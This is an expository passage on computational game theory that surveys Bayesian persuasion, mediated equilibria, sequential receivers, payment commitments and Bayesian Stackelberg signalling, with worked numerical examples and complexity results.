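For larger games, *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) replaces the linear program with a zero-sum game between the mediator and a deviator. Chance secretly decides whether there is a deviator and which player the deviator replaces. The mediator receives the objective value when everyone is honest, and loses λ times whatever a deviator gains. If λ is large enough, the mediator's best strategy gives an optimal equilibrium.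 Standard learning methods for zero-sum games approach this equilibrium with an error of order 1/T^(1/4) after T rounds. The error falls to order 1/√T with optimism, a technique in which each player treats the latest round as a forecast of the next. Ordinary repeated play does not guarantee this convergence. On 23 benchmark games, the method was typically more than ten times faster than linear programming. A large λ widens the range of payoffs, which caused trouble for deep reinforcement learning, so for a sequential auction the paper instead solves a series of zero-sum games with bounded payoffs.

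### Senders who know the state

A mediator may also know something that no player has seen. In Bayesian persuasion, a model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, a sender commits to a signalling scheme before she observes a chance outcome called the state. The scheme fixes the probability of each signal in each state. The receiver knows the scheme, sees the signal, updates his beliefs and acts. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) formalizes the choice of a scheme as the choice of a set of possible beliefs whose average equals the receiver's original belief.

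Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games*, use the example of an incumbent firm that knows whether a market is easy or hard. A potential entrant can enter, propose a partnership or stay out. The following payoffs, with the incumbent's first, reproduce the values they give:

| Market | Enter | Partnership | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (probability 0.3) | −1, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
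| Hard (probability 0.7) | −1, −2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

If the incumbent says nothing, the entrant proposes a partnership and she gets 0. If she always reveals the state, he enters the easy market and stays out of the hard one, and she gets 0.4. Under her best scheme, she recommends a partnership whenever the market is easy and 3/14 of the time when it is hard. An entrant who hears "partnership" then believes the market is easy with probability ⅔ and is just willing to obey. This scheme gives her 0.55.

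She can get more if the entrant has to decide whether to obey before he hears the signal, for example by signing a contract. She then recommends a partnership exactly when the market is easy. He would rather enter once he hears that, but he has already agreed to obey. Obeying gives him 0.3 on average, the same as always proposing a partnership, and she gets 0.7. Agreeing in advance is called *ex ante* persuasion and corresponds to coarse correlated equilibrium. Deciding after the signal is called *ex interim* persuasion and corresponds to ordinary correlated equilibrium. In another example, the sender gets (k + 5)/4 from *ex ante* persuasion and 3/2 from *ex interim* persuasion, so the advantage of *ex ante* persuasion grows without limit as k grows.

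### Receivers who play a sequential game

Celli and colleagues let several receivers play an extensive-form game whose payoffs depend on the state. The sender recommends a whole plan to each receiver before play. They find that, with *ex ante* persuasion, computing the best scheme takes polynomial time for two receivers and is NP-hard for three or more. The problem remains NP-hard even with only one possible state, because it is then the problem of finding the best NFCCE in a three-player game without chance moves.

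For two receivers, their algorithm works like the one for the best NFCCE in games without chance moves, except that at each step it tries every state as well as every leaf. This method normally fails when there is a private chance move, but it works here because the sender sees the state and can use a different lottery for each one.

The number of states matters too. Celli and colleagues assume that each action has a random type, independent of the others, so a game with 30 actions and two types each has about a billion states. They reduce this number by replacing the independent types with a lottery over a few states that keeps the probabilities of each action's type the same. This step looks unsafe because it can change the sender's best payoff. Suppose one receiver chooses between two actions, each independently good with probability ½, and he and the sender both get 1 if the chosen action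 is good. The sender can recommend a good action ¾ of the time. If the lottery instead has two equally likely states, each with exactly one good action, she can always recommend one. The algorithm is sound if the input lists every state with its true probability, but the result for independent types seems to need a different proof.

*Ex interim* persuasion is harder. Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu proved that with independent action types it is #P-hard even for one receiver, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. With two receivers in a sequential game, it is NP-hard even if there is only one state, because the problem is then to find the best NFCE.

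A sender who advises move by move can do better than one who speaks only once. If she remembers everything and always learns the information set of the player she is advising, Zhang and Sandholm's linear program finds her best scheme in polynomial time for any number of receivers. She then knows the state, and the input tree has to list its possible values. This differs from the NP-hard case of three receivers because she can adapt her advice to what has happened so far.

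One of their examples shows why a sender might reveal only part of what she knows. Chance picks one of four situations with equal probability:

- In two of them, one of the two players can quit, which gives that player 0 and the other 1. If the player does not quit, both pick heads or tails, with the other player picking first and unseen. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1.
- In the other two, the first player guesses which of them it is, and both players get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if not.

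Every NFCCE gives each player a payoff of ½. If everyone sees everything, the average payoff is still ½, because the player who could quit stays, sees the other's choice and wins. A sender who reveals only the answer to the guess gives each player ¾, because the guess is then always right and the players still quit when they can.

Some studies consider a single receiver who makes a series of decisions. In *Sequential Information Design* (2022), the sender sees the chance moves in the receiver's decision tree and signals at each of his decision points. When states can recur, as in a Markov game, the sender's signals may need to depend on the history. *Information Bargaining* (2025) cites work by Bernasconi and colleagues showing that signals based only on the current state are not optimal. It also describes a scheme by Jiarui Gan and colleagues in which the sender stops giving information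 once the receiver ignores a recommendation. Zhang and Sandholm point out that signals in a game tree can already depend on the whole history, so the gap in complexity between short-sighted and far-sighted receivers disappears there.

The difference between fractional and whole items in the knapsack game reappears when players can commit to payments. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies players who, before the state is drawn, promise payments that depend on the state and the receiver's action. With two actions, finding the sender's best fixed promise is NP-hard, but if she can randomise privately between promises, an exact algorithm finds the best lottery in O(n log n) time. That lottery uses at most two promises, which differ in only one state, just as the leader in the knapsack game needed to randomise over only one item. For any number of actions,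 the best randomised promises can be computed in polynomial time and give the sender the same payoff as Bayesian persuasion, with extra payments to the receiver if the sender can transfer money.

### Followers with hidden types

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the sender is a leader who signals about her own action to a follower with a hidden type. In one example, the leader is a large firm and the follower is a start-up. If she can send each type a separate signal, her best policy is to put her research team on each product half the time. When the start-up specialises in product 1, she says "leave" whenever the team is on product 1 and half the time when it is on product 2. When the start-up specialises in product 2, she always says "leave". Xu and colleagues give her payoff as 0.875, which is correct if the two types are equally likely. With the stated probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, it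 is 0.8625, as Li and Zhu report in *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry*.

The policy fails if the firm has to ask the start-up for its type, because the product 2 type gains by lying. If he is honest, he learns nothing and gets 0. If he claims to be the product 1 type, he hears "leave" ¾ of the time. He infers from it that the team is probably on product 1, so he enters and earns ⅓ on average. When he hears "enter", he knows that the team is on product 2 and stays out. Lying therefore earns him ¼ on average.

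Xu and colleagues require that no follower type gain by reporting another type and then responding optimally to each signal. These constraints can be written as linear inequalities, so the problem can still be solved in polynomial time. In the example, the firm now puts the team on product 1 with probability 6/11, on product 2 with probability 4/11, and on holiday with probability 1/11. It drives out the product 1 type 9/11 of the time and the product 2 type 8/11 of the time, for a payoff of about 0.777. This is less than the 0.8625 it could get by knowing the type, but more than the 0.55 it gets without signals. Signals do not help the leader in zero-sum games, because the follower would use any information against her.

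If the leader has a hidden type instead, and the follower has only one type, a polynomial-size linear program again finds the leader's best combination of action and signal. Bayesian persuasion is the special case in which the leader has information but no action to take.

Some of these games remain hard even with signals, because the leader can have exponentially many actions. In a security game, for example, a defender chooses which k of n targets to protect. Xu and colleagues prove that finding her best signalling policy is NP-hard when the attacker's type is hidden, even if each type is interested in at most four targets. The problem takes polynomial time if each type can only attack one target of its own or not attack, like a passenger who either dodges the fare at the nearest station or buys a ticket. It also takes polynomial time if only the defender has a hidden type and her best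 response to a given attack can be computed in polynomial time.
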